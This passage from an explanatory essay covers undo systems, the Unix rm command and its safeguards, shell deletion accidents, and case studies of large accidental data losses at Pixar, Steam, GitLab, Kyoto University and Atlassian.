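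The text alone often doesn't show what the authors intended. Prakash and Knister imagine one author who rewrites a paper's abstract and another who reads the new abstract and changes a later section to match. The two edits are far apart, so a program that compares positions would let the first author restore the old abstract, and the paper would contradict itself. Whether the program should allow this depends on what the authors want.

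The same uncertainty affects a single user. "aYb" was the right answer above only if the person wanted Y between a and b. Someone filling in a code whose third character has a special meaning would have wanted Y at position 2 whatever came before it, so "abY" would be correct. Dix argues in *Moving Between Contexts* that doing the "same" thing in a different context has no simple meaning. In *Undo and History*, Dix adds that formal analysis of undo among several users confirmed that some "nasty cases" will always remain, and suggests that designers concentrate on helping people make their own repairs.

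### Undo for a whole system

An editor's undo covers only that program's documents, but someone who runs a server can damage the data of many programs at once. *Undo for Sysadmin* lists cases that need a broader undo, including a mistyped command that deletes every file in a folder and a software upgrade that must be rolled back without losing users' data.

A snapshot applies the saved-state method to a file, disk or database by preserving its state at one moment. Taking one usually involves little copying, because the system records which disk blocks hold the current data and writes later changes to other blocks, leaving the old ones unchanged. A snapshot can therefore take moments to create, and it takes up more space only as the live data changes.

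A continuously updated copy is no substitute for a saved earlier state. Brown explains in *Coping with Human Error* that such copies protect against errors that affect only one of them, such as a disk failure. A deletion or a bad upgrade reaches all of them at once. The copies also don't fully protect against mistakes in handling disks. Brown asked five trained people with printed instructions to replace a failed disk in a set designed to survive the loss of one. On the Linux system, they made fatal errors in 3 of 31 attempts.

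Restoring a snapshot discards everything people have done since it was taken. An operator who discovers at noon that a 9 a.m. upgrade has been corrupting mail can go back to 9 a.m., but everyone loses three hours of messages. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email server that addresses this problem. They cited earlier studies that attributed roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator error.

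Their method has three steps. The operator first rewinds the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the damage, then repairs the cause, for example by removing the bad upgrade or correcting a spam filter. Finally, the system replays users' actions and incoming mail since the snapshot on the repaired server. To make replay possible, a separate program sits between the users and the mail server and logs each request before the server handles it. It records what the user asked for, such as "delete this message", rather than what the server did, because the server may have done the wrong thing.

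Brown and Patterson ran into the same difficulty that the "ab" example shows. The standard protocol for reading mail refers to messages by numbers, which change whenever a message arrives or disappears. If the repair removes message 3, a logged request to delete message 5 would delete the wrong message. They therefore gave every message a permanent identifier, hidden in its header, and logged that instead of the number.

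Replay can also change things people have already seen. For example, a corrected spam filter may remove a message that someone read an hour ago. The system compares what each user originally saw with what the replay produces, and if something is missing or altered, it puts an explanation and apology in the user's mailbox. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the replay changes its text, the decision to delete may no longer make sense, so the system generally cancels the deletion as a precaution.

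They measured the overhead with simulated traffic for 10,000 users at the daily peak. Logging added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to a typical session, spread across all the user's actions. Half an hour of traffic produced about 96 megabytes of log, excluding useless data written by a bug. At that rate, a single 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of history for all 10,000 users. This was affordable in 2003, and storage has become far cheaper since.

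Recovery was slower. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. The storage device's restore function took eight seconds, but it destroyed all later snapshots, so an operator who rewound too far could not go forward again. Replay ran at 1.3 times the speed of the original traffic, or about 23 minutes for half an hour of mail. Reversing a half-hour-old error at peak load would therefore take a little over half an hour. During that time, new mail would wait, and users could read their mailboxes but not change them.

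Brown reports that the system made recovery easier in user studies and lost significantly less of users' data than backups did. Brown, Chung and Kakes found the same benefits in *Experience with Evaluating Human-Assisted Recovery Processes*, but also areas where the system's behaviour needed improvement. The system's complexity is a larger obstacle to copying the idea. Brown and Patterson wrote about 25,000 lines of code, roughly half of which applied only to email. Another service would need its own rules for what to log and what to do when replay contradicts what people have already seen.

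### What undo cannot reach

A system can undo changes only to things it controls. It can't make someone forget a message or retrieve a parcel from a customer. According to Brown's (2003) slides, titled *Undo*, whole-system undo is possible only if the system can intercept everything it sends to the outside world and can still cancel or change it for a while afterwards. The slides give missile launch control as an example of a poor candidate.

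Designers can sometimes leave time to correct a mistake by delaying its effects. When the email server can't deliver a message, it notifies the sender that it will keep trying, and waits about four hours before declaring failure. If a configuration error caused the problem, the operator can fix it in that time and the message arrives late but intact. Trash folders and delayed deletion rely on the same idea. But Brown points out that someone troubleshooting an outage at a command line couldn't work if every command took two minutes to take effect.

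Other effects require a compensating action. Brown suggests that if undoing an error in an auction site's software changes who won, the site could apply its existing rules for withdrawn bids and disputed results. That may cost more than letting the wrong result stand, so the operator would have to compare the two costs before deciding to undo.

Time is the other main limit. Brown cites research in which people could detect 70% to 86% of errors immediately after making them. A recovery window of a few minutes would give people time to undo most of those errors, but not errors they discover days later.

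Longer histories help, but they have gaps. Brown and Patterson's storage device could hold 31 snapshots, so they kept up to 20 from the past day and spread the rest over as much as a month. If someone had deleted "Reports 2024" six weeks earlier, every snapshot that contained it might be gone. A report written on a Tuesday and deleted that Thursday could fall between two weekly snapshots. Late discovery also makes replay take longer, because there is more to replay. At 1.3 times the original speed, a full day of peak traffic would take more than 18 hours to replay, although real traffic falls at night.

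Restoring an earlier state can itself cause harm. Joyner, McCune and colleagues warn in *Design for Recovery* that rolling back an unstable software release may reopen security holes that the release had closed. Saved states also can't repair some errors. If an operator shuts down the wrong server, the data is intact, but a snapshot can't undo the hour users spent without the service.

### Whether undo makes people take more risks

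People who trust undo may take less care. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, accept that undo is extremely useful, partly because it encourages people to explore. But people who explore more freely also make more errors. If undo works 99% of the time, they come to rely on it, and some of their errors will fall into the remaining 1%, causing losses that more careful people without undo would have avoided.

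Dix and colleagues take their examples from two versions of Microsoft Word. In Word 5.1, a person could delete some text, switch to a different page view and still undo the deletion, but if they switched to the outline view, Word greyed out the undo command. Word 6 fixed this and allowed up to 100 steps of undo, but this created a new danger. Someone scrolling through the list of past commands could go back too far and end up with a blank page. Redo would restore everything, but if the person brushed the space bar first, Word treated the space as a new command and discarded the redo list, losing up to 100 commands' worth of work. Dix and colleagues suggested asking for confirmation after a large undo. A prompt is reasonable there because it would appear rarely and come as a surprise.

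Dix and colleagues offer an argument but no measurements. The study of Word 5.1 that they cite, by Wright, Monk and Harrison, found that people could not always predict what undo would do. This supports the idea that people sometimes rely on undo where it doesn't work, but it doesn't show that they became less careful. Brown and Patterson wrote that it was important to find out how undo affects operators' behaviour, but left the question to later work. The experiments outlined in Brown's slides could not have settled it. Participants were to take over a server and repair a problem left by the previous shift, which tests how well people recover from an existing error, not whether having undo leads them to make more errors.

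Without data, arithmetic can still indicate how large the effect would have to be. If undo reverses a share r of a person's errors, they will have more permanent losses than before only if they make more than 1/(1 − r) times as many errors. If undo reverses 99% of errors, they would have to make over 100 times as many, which is hard to believe for someone using a word processor. At 90%, they would have to make over ten times as many. At 50%, they would have to make over twice as many, which is quite plausible.

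This calculation treats all losses as equal, but the errors that undo misses may well be the more serious ones. It also assumes that people adjust their care to the program they are using. Habits formed where undo nearly always works can carry over to places where it doesn't. For example, someone used to a Trash folder may delete files just as freely at a command line that has none.

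## Deleting files on the desktop and at the command line

A laptop user who drags the folder "Reports 2024" to the Trash usually has days or weeks to recover it. If they delete it by typing a command in a terminal window instead, they usually have no time to recover it.

### The trash and the ways around it

The Windows Recycle Bin and the trash folders of macOS and Linux desktops work in much the same way. When someone deletes a folder called "Reports 2024" in Windows, Windows moves it to a hidden folder on the same drive and renames it so that it can't clash with another deleted folder with the same name. Windows also records the original location and the time of deletion. If the person chooses Restore, Windows reads this record and puts the folder back.

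Since Windows 8, Windows has by default moved files to the Recycle Bin without a prompt, as Platt had recommended in 2005. It still displays a prompt before deleting anything permanently.

The recovery window has no fixed length. Windows limits the size of the bin on each drive and removes the oldest items when it needs room. A person who deletes little may find a file there years later, while someone who throws away a few large videos can push out last week's reports. There are also several ways to delete a file without any recovery window:

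| | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut for permanent deletion | Shift+Delete | Option+Command+Delete |
| Automatic emptying | When the bin is full, or after a set time if Storage Sense is on | After 30 days, if the person turns this on |
| File on a network drive | Usually deleted at once, after a prompt | Usually deleted at once, after a prompt |
| File too large for the bin | Deleted at once, after a prompt | No fixed limit |

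The prompt for deleting files from a network drive should work well at home, where it is rare enough to surprise people. In an office that keeps all its files on a server, it appears at every deletion, and people will soon answer it by habit.

Moving files to the trash doesn't free disk space, so people tend to empty the trash when the disk is full. Because they are thinking about space, they may not check what else is in there. Only the file manager and other programs written to use the trash put files in it. If someone opens last year's report, replaces the text and saves it under the same name, the old version does not go to the trash.

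### From dsw to rm

The command for deleting files on Unix, Linux and macOS is `rm`, short for "remove". It deletes files without moving them to the trash.

According to Fischer's *A Brief History of the 'rm' and 'rmdir' commands*, the 1971 version of `rm` had no options. It deleted even files that their owners had marked read-only, though its manual said it "probably should ask". A version from January 1973 introduced a prompt for read-only files, along with `-f`, which suppresses the prompt, and `-r`, which deletes a directory and everything inside it.

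For years, anyone who wanted to choose file by file what to delete had to use a separate program, `dsw`. Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, explained its origin in a message reproduced in *On the etymology of dsw* (clyde, 1981). The name stood for "delete from switches". The user set a number on the computer's front panel, and `dsw` printed the name of the file at that position in the directory and left behind a small program to delete it. Ritchie wrote that `dsw` took two minutes to write and was created to get rid of one file with an untypable character in its name.

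A later version of `dsw` went through the directory and waited for "yes" or "no" at each file, with no indication of which answer meant delete. Norman imagined a user who sees "important-file", thinks "yes, I had better keep that", types "yes" and deletes it. In 1979 the `-i` option of `rm` replaced `dsw`.

The Linux manual page *rm(1)* describes these options in the current GNU version, which most Linux systems use:

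| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| None | Prompts only for write-protected files, and only if a terminal supplies the input |
| `-i` | Prompts before every removal |
| `-I` | Prompts once before removing more than three files, or a directory and its contents |
| `-f` | Never prompts, and ignores files that don't exist |

By default, `rm` prompts for confirmation only before deleting write-protected files. People seldom write-protect work they are still editing, so `rm -r "Reports 2024"` deletes a year of it without a prompt.

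With `-i`, the prompts quickly become unmanageable. Under the current standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024), `rm` prompts once for each file and twice for each directory, before entering it and before removing it. Deleting a directory of 214 files therefore produces 216 prompts, and few people will read the 200th carefully.

The `-I` option is a compromise that the Linux manual page calls less intrusive than `-i` "while still giving protection against most mistakes", though the page gives no measurements. Developers of DragonFly BSD, another Unix-like system, discussed a patch for the option in October 2004, in a thread where Ruigrok (2004) and others described commands that had affected more than they intended. The GNU prompt gives the number of items the user listed but not their names. The number helps someone who expected two files and sees 214, but it doesn't help someone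 who named the wrong folder.

### How one space empties a folder

People type commands into a shell, a program that splits each line at the spaces and passes the pieces to the command. A folder name like "Reports 2024" therefore needs quotation marks. Without them, `rm -r` receives two names, "Reports" and "2024", and if another folder is called "Reports", it deletes that one instead.

The shell also expands wildcards. An asterisk stands for any run of characters, so `*.o` matches every name that ends in ".o". Programmers often delete such files, because a compiler can produce them again from the source code. Suppose a folder contains the source file `main.c`, some notes and two of these files:

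| Typed | Names that `rm` receives |
|---|---|
| `rm *.o` | `main.o`, `util.o` |
| `rm * .o` | `main.c`, `main.o`, `notes.txt`, `util.o`, `.o` |

With the stray space, the asterisk is a separate word and matches everything except hidden files. `rm` deletes all four files, then prints an error because it can't find one called ".o". The `-f` option suppresses that error.

`rm` cannot detect the stray space in `rm * .foo`, because the shell expands `*` first and passes `rm` the same list as if the person had typed every name. *The UNIX-HATERS Handbook* (Garfinkel, Weise and Strassmann, 1994) blames this design for much of the damage and points out that even Microsoft's DOS asked for confirmation of `del *.*`. It also quotes FAQ advice to newcomers to regard `rm * .foo` as "a rite of passage".

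The same mechanism causes other accidents. One person in the handbook typed `rm *>o` instead of `rm *.o`, probably by holding Shift too long, since ">" shares a key with the full stop on many keyboards. The shell created an empty file called "o", and `rm` deleted the rest. A student who had a file named "-r" typed `rm *` to delete the ordinary files in a directory. `rm` treated the name as the `-r` option and deleted the subdirectories as well, leaving only "-r". Some people exploited this quirk by keeping a file named "-i" in important directories, so that a careless `rm *` would ask for confirmation before deleting each file.

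The shell is a better place for a check because it receives the asterisk as typed. The Z shell, the default on Macs since 2019, prompts before running `rm` with a bare asterisk, which catches the stray space in `rm * .o`. Because people answer "yes" by reflex, it also has an option to ignore the keyboard for ten seconds first. But it doesn't prompt if someone types `rm *.c` instead of `rm *.o` and deletes the source code.

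### Protecting the root directory

A stray space in a delete command does the most damage after a path's opening slash. GNU's *Treating / specially* gives the example of someone who means to delete `/tmp/junk` but types `rm -rf / tmp/junk`. A slash alone means the root directory, which contains everything else on the system.

In *Slash is Safe*, Beck describes how Sun Microsystems stopped `rm` from deleting the root directory in Solaris 10. Some engineers were exchanging horror stories one Friday afternoon when one of them asked why they didn't fix `rm`. Beck did so with trivial changes to the code.

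When a developer of NetBSD, another Unix-like system, suggested copying this in October 2004, colleagues objected. One asked whether they should also forbid `cd / && rm -rf *`, which goes to the root directory and deletes its contents. Waddell (2004) sarcastically welcomed the idea of child-proofing the whole system. Soda (2004) asked what Solaris did about `rm -rf *` in the root directory and doubted that an operating system should try to prevent such mistakes.

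Soda had found a gap in the check. The shell replaces the asterisk with the names of the directories inside the root, so `rm` never receives the root itself and the check doesn't apply. A contributor to the FreeBSD thread *Protection from the dreaded "rm -fr /"* had run into this. A scheduled job was supposed to change to a folder of temporary files and run `rm -fr *`. After another administrator removed the folder, the first step failed, and the second ran in the root directory. A script for the game service Steam got past the check in a similar way in 2015. Joining the scheduled job's two steps with `&&` would have prevented the accident, because the shell then runs the second only if the first succeeds. The contributor still opposed root protection, considering it an ad hoc fix for a rare case.

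Most systems now stop `rm` from deleting the root directory. GNU had offered this protection as an option since 2003, and Eggert (2006) made it the default. Users can override it with `--no-preserve-root`, which they have had to type in full since a change by GNU coreutils (2016), although GNU commands usually accept shortened options. The Open Group's *The Single UNIX Specification, Version 2* (1997) protected only the current directory and its parent. The 2024 edition also requires `rm` to refuse to delete the root.

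The check seems worthwhile to me even though it prevents only one form of the accident, because it almost never gets in users' way.

### The dispute of 1981

Norman's interest in such accidents was partly personal. In an article for the trade magazine *Datamation*, Norman admitted to once deleting every file in a directory by typing an extra space. The draft, *The Truth about Unix* (Norman, 1981), complained that the commands for copying and moving files overwrote existing ones without warning, and that the standard editor would quit when the user typed "q", even if that discarded an hour's unsaved work. Norman had eventually changed `rm` to move files to a directory called "deleted" and keep them there until the end of the session.

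Some replies were plain contempt. One compared Unix to old age, which was "not for sissies". Others made three serious arguments.

Commands have to be able to run inside scripts, which are files of commands that the shell carries out in order. James Jones, a Unix user, wanted a program to save all the mail from one sender, then print and delete the rest, but the mail command needed a person to respond to its output. A deletion command that always required confirmation would be just as hard to automate.

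This argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out prompts for people. `rm` already checks whether its input comes from a terminal before prompting about a write-protected file. The check is imperfect because a script that someone starts by hand normally has the terminal as its input too, but it shows that one command can treat people and scripts differently.

The second argument was that silence lets people combine commands. Unix can feed the output of one program into another, so if the command that lists the logged-in users also printed a heading, a program that counted the lines would count one user too many. Michael Lesk of Bell Labs made this point in a rebuttal that *Datamation* printed with the article. But it applies only to ordinary output, because prompts and error messages can go to a separate channel, which the next program doesn't read. Jerry Wall, who ran the Unix system at the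 University of Illinois computer science department, explained that early programmers had no easy way to write to that channel, but that this had changed by Version 7, released in 1979. So the case for silence was already weaker when Norman was writing.

The third argument was that anyone who wants a safeguard can add one. Nowicki (1981) wrote in *Misunderstanding about Unix* that the basic commands were meant to be simple and powerful, with friendlier ones built on top. Two Stanford students had done this with a shell that let people delete a file, undelete it, and later expunge it for good. Nowicki admitted that users everywhere kept reinventing the same things. Norman added that beginners needed such changes most but found them hardest to set up.

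Two administrators reported that users resisted or bypassed the prompts they added. At Illinois, so many users objected to a version of `rm` that asked before deleting a large number of files that the programmers made it optional for each user. Langston (1981) describes in *Answer to "criticisms of Unix"* how he gave novices a command called `del`, which listed the files and waited for confirmation. About once a week, one of them would come in, delighted to have discovered `rm`, which didn't ask. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that many people will stop using a prompt if they can avoid it, probably before they have the accident it was meant to prevent.

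Neither side had measurements. In *Reply to UNIX Objections*, Ned Horvath (1982) complained that Norman had described problems without proposing testable changes. That was a little unfair, because Norman's "deleted" directory was such a proposal, and it relied on undo instead of a prompt. Lesk also preferred undo, arguing that no system can foresee every mistake and "human hindsight is undoubtedly better than machine foresight". In *More Drivel*, Jones (1981) agreed that people should seldom have to take irreversible actions, because such actions lead to lost work and make people afraid to try new commands.

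In *Norton Go Home! We don't want you!*, Sill (1991) supported giving ordinary users a separate set of less powerful commands, with `delete` in place of `rm`. Standard Unix never adopted such a set. In *A Paper by dmr in 1984*, Cole (2020) observed that people now make the same complaints about Linux.

### How people remove the prompts

The simplest way to remove a prompt is to use a force option. Under The Open Group's standard, if someone gives `rm` both `-i` and `-f`, the later one takes effect. This undermines a popular safeguard, an alias that makes the shell replace `rm` with `rm -i`. If someone with this alias types `rm -rf "Reports 2024"`, the shell runs `rm -i -rf "Reports 2024"`, and the `-f` cancels the `-i`. People who have had to answer 216 prompts have good reason to make a habit of typing `-rf`.

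Many programs have an "assume yes" option. On Debian and Ubuntu, `apt-get -y` installs and removes software without asking, though it stops if the change would remove an essential package. The disk repair program `fsck` has a `-y` option that accepts every repair it proposes. AI agents have a similar bypass mode, which lets them act without any approval prompts.

If a program has no option to skip its prompts, people can supply the answers automatically. The command `yes` prints "y" repeatedly, and `yes | rm -i *` feeds those lines to `rm` as replies. This works because `rm -i` accepts answers from any source. Without `-i`, piping any input to `rm` removes the prompt for write-protected files, because `rm` shows that prompt only when its input comes from a terminal.

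Nobody is there to answer a prompt when a scheduled script runs, so the people who write these scripts have to choose in advance between a command that never prompts and one that may stall or skip files. They usually choose the first. This means they decide what to delete when they write the script, and the folders may have changed by the time it runs.

Aliases also teach people to rely on a prompt that other machines don't have. Someone who types `rm *` on a colleague's computer without the alias, expecting to pick out files one by one, will lose them all. Even on the person's own machine, `sudo rm`, which deletes files with an administrator's powers, ignores the alias, because shells normally expand an alias only at the start of a command. Randal Schwartz, a system administrator whom Garfinkel and colleagues quote, asked people to leave `rm` alone and give the cautious version its own name,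 such as `del`. Typing `del` on a machine without it produces an error message and deletes nothing.

### Dry runs and plans

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. The simplest way to do one at the command line is to put `echo` before the command. `echo rm * .o` prints the command with the matching file names filled in, and anyone who sees `main.c` among them can stop. Some programs have a dry run built in. The copying program `rsync` can delete files at the destination that no longer exist at the source, and its `--dry-run` option lists them first. `git clean` deletes files that the version control system Git isn't tracking, and by default it won't run unless the user requests a dry run, a menu or a forced deletion.

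A dry run has an advantage over a yes-or-no prompt because it shows what would be deleted, and the person has asked to see it. But people do one only if they suspect a problem or habitually check. Retyping the command afterwards can introduce a stray space, so it is safer to recall the previous line and remove only the `echo`. Files that appear between the two runs won't have been listed. Like a prompt that names the folder, the list also won't help someone who is wrong about having a backup.

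PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, has standard options for dry runs and confirmation prompts. `-WhatIf` makes a command describe each action and its target without carrying it out, and `-Confirm` makes it ask before each action. A command's developer also rates its impact as none, low, medium or high. Even without `-Confirm`, PowerShell prompts if that rating is at least as high as the user's threshold, which is high by default.

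`Remove-Item`, which deletes files without using the Recycle Bin, is rated medium, so it normally runs without a prompt. The exception is when someone tries to delete a folder that isn't empty without specifying that its contents should go too. `Clear-RecycleBin` is rated high and does prompt, so by default PowerShell is more likely to ask for confirmation when the files have already been thrown away. Users can lower the threshold to medium, but they will then also get prompts for harmless commands, such as creating a file. Because the rating depends on the command and not the target, it is the same for deleting an empty temporary file as for deleting a year's work.

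`-WhatIf` also depends on each command implementing it correctly. If a script calls a program that doesn't support it, that program actually runs. A command can also accept the option but fail to apply it to one of its steps, which is worse than not offering it, because the user believes that nothing will happen.

Terraform, a program for managing servers, databases and other cloud resources, makes a dry run part of normal use. The user describes the desired resources in configuration files. `terraform plan` compares these with what exists and lists everything it would create, change or destroy, ending with a count such as "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". `terraform apply` shows the plan again and goes ahead only if the user types "yes" in full. Users can also save a plan and apply exactly that one later, and Terraform rejects it if its own record of the resources has changed since.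 A saved plan is therefore much less likely than a command previewed with `echo` to do something other than what the user checked.

Someone still has to read the plan. Changing one database setting can force Terraform to destroy the database and build a new one, and the line that shows this may be among hundreds of routine ones. The plan also doesn't show what the database contains, so "1 to destroy" looks the same for an empty test system and for all of a company's orders. The `prevent_destroy` setting makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy a given resource, but it sits in the resource's own configuration block, so deleting the whole block also removes the protection. The `-auto-approve` option, which automated systems commonly use, skips the confirmation prompt.

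### A trash folder for the shell

Command-line users can also move files to the trash instead of deleting them permanently. On Linux, `gio trash` and the `trash-put` command from the trash-cli package use the same trash folder as the desktop, and recent versions of macOS include a `trash` command. If a stray space in a command sends the wrong files to the trash, the user can recover them until someone empties it.

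Trash commands protect only the deletions that go through them. Scripts and other programs still use `rm` or delete files directly. Replacing `rm` with a trash command would cover more deletions, but Schwartz warned that scripts might then fill the disk with files they were meant to remove. The trash-cli developers also advise against it, partly because `trash-put` accepts directories without the `-r` that `rm` requires.

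Phil Agre had used such a replacement for `rm` by 1990, and described its effect in a message that Garfinkel and colleagues reprint. It only renamed files, and an "undelete" command could bring them back, so Agre became "somewhat incautious about deleting files". But the delete command in the Emacs editor didn't work this way, and files deleted there were gone. When deleting a file, Agre had to remember which kind of deletion the program performed, even though the command felt the same in both. The cloud host Railway later had a similar difference between two ways of deleting.

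## Deletions by people and scripts that could not be undone

In each of the five cases below, a command immediately deleted far more than anyone intended, without first moving it to a trash folder. A copy of at least some of the data usually existed elsewhere. How much the owners lost depended largely on the state of that copy, which several discovered only when they needed it.

### *Toy Story 2*, 1998

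This story comes from people's memories, because Pixar published no report at the time, so the figures are best treated as approximate. The best-known versions are from Oren Jacob, a technical director on the film, in interviews more than a decade later, and from Pixar's co-founder Ed Catmull, in his memoir *Creativity, Inc.* (2014).

The film's characters, sets and animation were files on shared Unix machines. Someone, probably trying to clear out unwanted files, ran `rm -r -f *` in a directory that contained most of the production. Jacob and some colleagues happened to be looking at the folder for Woody, the main character, and saw that it held fewer files each time they listed it. They phoned the machine room and asked someone to unplug the machine. Catmull recalled that about 90% of the film was gone by then.

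Pixar had backups, but nobody had checked that they worked. According to Jacob, the backup system had run out of space, and the error messages that should have revealed this never reached anyone. The team restored the film from the backup, ran tests that seemed to go well, and called the crew back to work. They realised several days later that the restored version was incomplete.

Galyn Susman, the supervising technical director, was working from home after having a baby, and her computer there held a fairly recent copy of the film. She and Jacob wrapped the machine in blankets and drove it to the studio. Staff combined her copy with the other versions, checking tens of thousands of files by hand.

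Catmull estimated that rebuilding the film from nothing would have taken 30 people a year. In the end, the deletion disrupted work for perhaps a couple of weeks. Pixar then rewrote the story and remade much of the film anyway, so it is unclear how much of the rescued work was in the finished film.

### Steam for Linux, 2015

Steam is Valve's program for buying and running games. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces a bug report that a user called keyvin opened on 14 January 2015. Keyvin had moved Steam's folder and started the program, which crashed. When keyvin restarted it, Steam reinstalled itself and seemed to work, but keyvin then noticed that all their files were gone.

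The script that starts Steam contained a line meant to empty Steam's own folder:

```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

`STEAMROOT` is a variable, a name that stands for a value, in this case the location of the folder. The shell puts in the value before it runs `rm`. With an invented user called Ann, the steps are:

| | Variable set correctly | Variable empty |
|---|---|---|
| Value of `STEAMROOT` | `/home/ann/Steam` | nothing |
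| After the shell inserts the value | `"/home/ann/Steam/"*` | `"/"*` |
| After the shell expands the asterisk | everything in Steam's folder | `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home`, `/media` and so on |

The slash after the variable's name is fixed text, so when the variable is empty, the slash remains and means the root directory. The quotation marks don't prevent this. The root protection in `rm` doesn't apply, just as it doesn't when someone types `rm -rf *` in the root directory.

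Slashdot's *Steam For Linux Bug Wipes Out All of a User's Files* (2015) explains that the variable could be empty if someone had moved Steam. The script found its folder by changing to it and printing the current location. If the change failed, the script printed nothing and continued with an empty value. CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* adds that some affected users had run the script with its `--reset` option. A comment on the line above the command read "Scary!", so someone at Valve had evidently been uneasy about it.

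The script did not check that the variable had a value. Writing `${STEAMROOT:?}` instead of `$STEAMROOT` would have been enough, since the shell then stops with an error if the variable is empty. The shell option `set -u`, a common precaution, would not have helped, because it stops a script that uses an unset variable, and this script had set the variable to an empty value.

bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* reports that the bug deleted users' own files on any connected drive, though file permissions protected the operating system. A user called keyvin lost the files on a 3-terabyte external drive used for backups. Most of the important files were also in online storage, where `rm` couldn't delete them, and keyvin called the loss "a huge hassle, but it is not a disaster". Another user reported losing a home directory. There is no count of how many people the bug affected,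 and keyvin thought it might be rare.

### GitLab's database, January 2017

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss code. In 2017, its primary database server, db1, handled all the work, while its secondary, db2, kept a continuously updated copy so it could take over if db1 failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer meant to empty the database directory on db2 but emptied the one on db1.

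The engineers had been dealing with heavy load for several hours. At about 23:00 the secondary, db2, fell so far behind that it could no longer catch up by itself, so they had to delete its data and copy everything again from the primary. One of them deleted the data, but the copying tool then hung without any useful output. It was waiting for the primary to start sending, which was normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the tool's documentation made this clear. After changing several settings to no effect, one engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left stray files on db2 and decided to empty the directory again.

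The engineer noticed the wrong server name after a second or two and stopped the command. An earlier notice by GitLab (2017) put the remaining data at about 4.5 of around 300 gigabytes. The team then looked for a backup:

| Method | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily export of the database to Amazon's online storage | The storage was empty, because the export had been failing |
| Daily snapshots of whole disks on Microsoft's Azure | GitLab had never turned them on for the database servers |
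| Continuous copy on db2 | The engineers had just deleted it in order to rebuild it |
| Daily snapshots for the test environment | These worked, but the latest automatic one was almost 24 hours old |

The export failed because the script ran on a server that had no database of its own. GitLab's software couldn't detect which version of the export tool it needed, so it defaulted to version 9.2. The live database was version 9.6, and the older tool stopped with an error. The system emailed an alert about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they weren't properly authenticated. Nobody noticed that the backups were missing because nobody was responsible for testing them.

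Luckily, an engineer had taken an extra snapshot by hand at about 17:20 the same day, to test a plan for spreading the database's load. The snapshot reduced the loss from almost a day of data to a little over six hours. But copying the data back from the test environment took around 18 hours because its disks were cheap and slow.

GitLab.com was down for about as long, and GitLab estimates that it permanently lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code itself survived because GitLab stored it separately.

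An unrelated deletion had contributed to the load that evening. A troll had reported a GitLab employee's account for abuse, and whoever handled the report accidentally scheduled the account for removal. A background job was therefore deleting the employee's data. GitLab's list of repairs included changing this process so that it no longer destroyed data outright.

The company also planned hourly snapshots, automated tests of its backups, someone responsible for data safety, and a clearer display of the server's name on the command line. It decided not to focus on blocking dangerous commands, arguing that a safer version of `rm` would protect only against accidental uses of that command, whereas good recovery procedures also help after disk corruption and other kinds of data loss.

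### Kyoto University's supercomputer, December 2021

Researchers who used Kyoto University's supercomputer kept their files on a storage system called /LARGE0. A program from the supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, regularly backed up the system and deleted its own log files once they were more than ten days old. In December 2021, the program deleted researchers' old files instead of its logs.

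According to HPE's letter of apology, which The Stack quotes in translation, HPE had revised the backup script and, to make it more readable, renamed a variable used by `find`, the command that located and deleted the old logs. HPE then installed the new script over the old one while the old one was still running. Bash, the shell that ran it, reads a script piece by piece as it runs, so it started with the old text and continued with the new. The old text had presumably set the variable under its old name, while the new text used the new name. Without a value for the variable, `find` searched /LARGE0 itself and deleted the old files there.

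This time `set -u` would probably have prevented the loss, because the variable had never been set. Installing the new script under a different name would have too, because the running job would have kept running the old script until it finished.

The deletion lasted 43 hours, from 17:32 on 14 December to 12:43 on 16 December. Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) gives the loss as about 77 terabytes, or 34 million files, belonging to 14 research groups. Nobody had changed these files since 3 December. The deletion may have lasted so long partly because people open such files less often than recently changed ones.

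Ten groups could restore their files from the backup, and four could not. The backup was a mirror, so each run deleted from the copy any file that had disappeared from the original. The university later confirmed that files could not be restored where the backup had run after the deletion, according to a rough translation of its statement in Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data* (2021). RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research* puts the unrecoverable part at about 28 terabytes. The deleted files in /LARGE0 were originals, although some reports, including The Stack's, describe them as backups.

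HPE accepted full responsibility and said it would do its best to compensate those affected. The university also suspended all backups until the end of January, so its other users spent more than six weeks without them.

When the backups resumed, the program no longer deleted a file from the copy as soon as it disappeared from the original. According to Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*, the new version keeps such files for about a week, depending on available space. That is long enough to recover from a disaster noticed within days, but a researcher who accidentally deletes one old dataset may not look for it until the next paper.

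### Atlassian's customer sites, April 2022

Atlassian makes Jira, Confluence and other software that companies use to organise their work. Each customer has a site that holds its Atlassian products and all their data, and can add smaller apps to that site. Atlassian had built the functions of one such app, Insight, into a main product, so it decided to delete the standalone version from every site that still had it.

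The team that requested the deletion was supposed to give another team a list of the apps' identifiers. According to Atlassian's review of the incident (2022), the list contained the sites' identifiers instead. On 5 April, engineers ran a script that passed the list to Atlassian's deletion API, the interface that programs use to request deletions.

This API deleted an app if it received an app's identifier, and a site with everything in it if it received a site's identifier. The request didn't have to state which kind of object the sender meant, so the software couldn't detect a mismatch. If the API had required a request such as "delete app 4821", it could have looked up 4821, found a site and refused.

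Atlassian's chief technology officer said the script could either mark data for deletion or delete it permanently (TechRadar, 2022). Marking was the normal choice and left the data recoverable, but the company sometimes had to delete data permanently for legal reasons. The engineers ran the script in the permanent mode.

Atlassian had taken several sensible precautions, none of which exposed the error:

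- Colleagues reviewed the script, but they checked which part of the API it called and how, not what the identifiers referred to.
- Engineers tried it in a test environment, where the customers' identifiers didn't exist.
- They first ran it on 30 real sites, and it worked correctly, because that list dated from before the misunderstanding and contained app identifiers.

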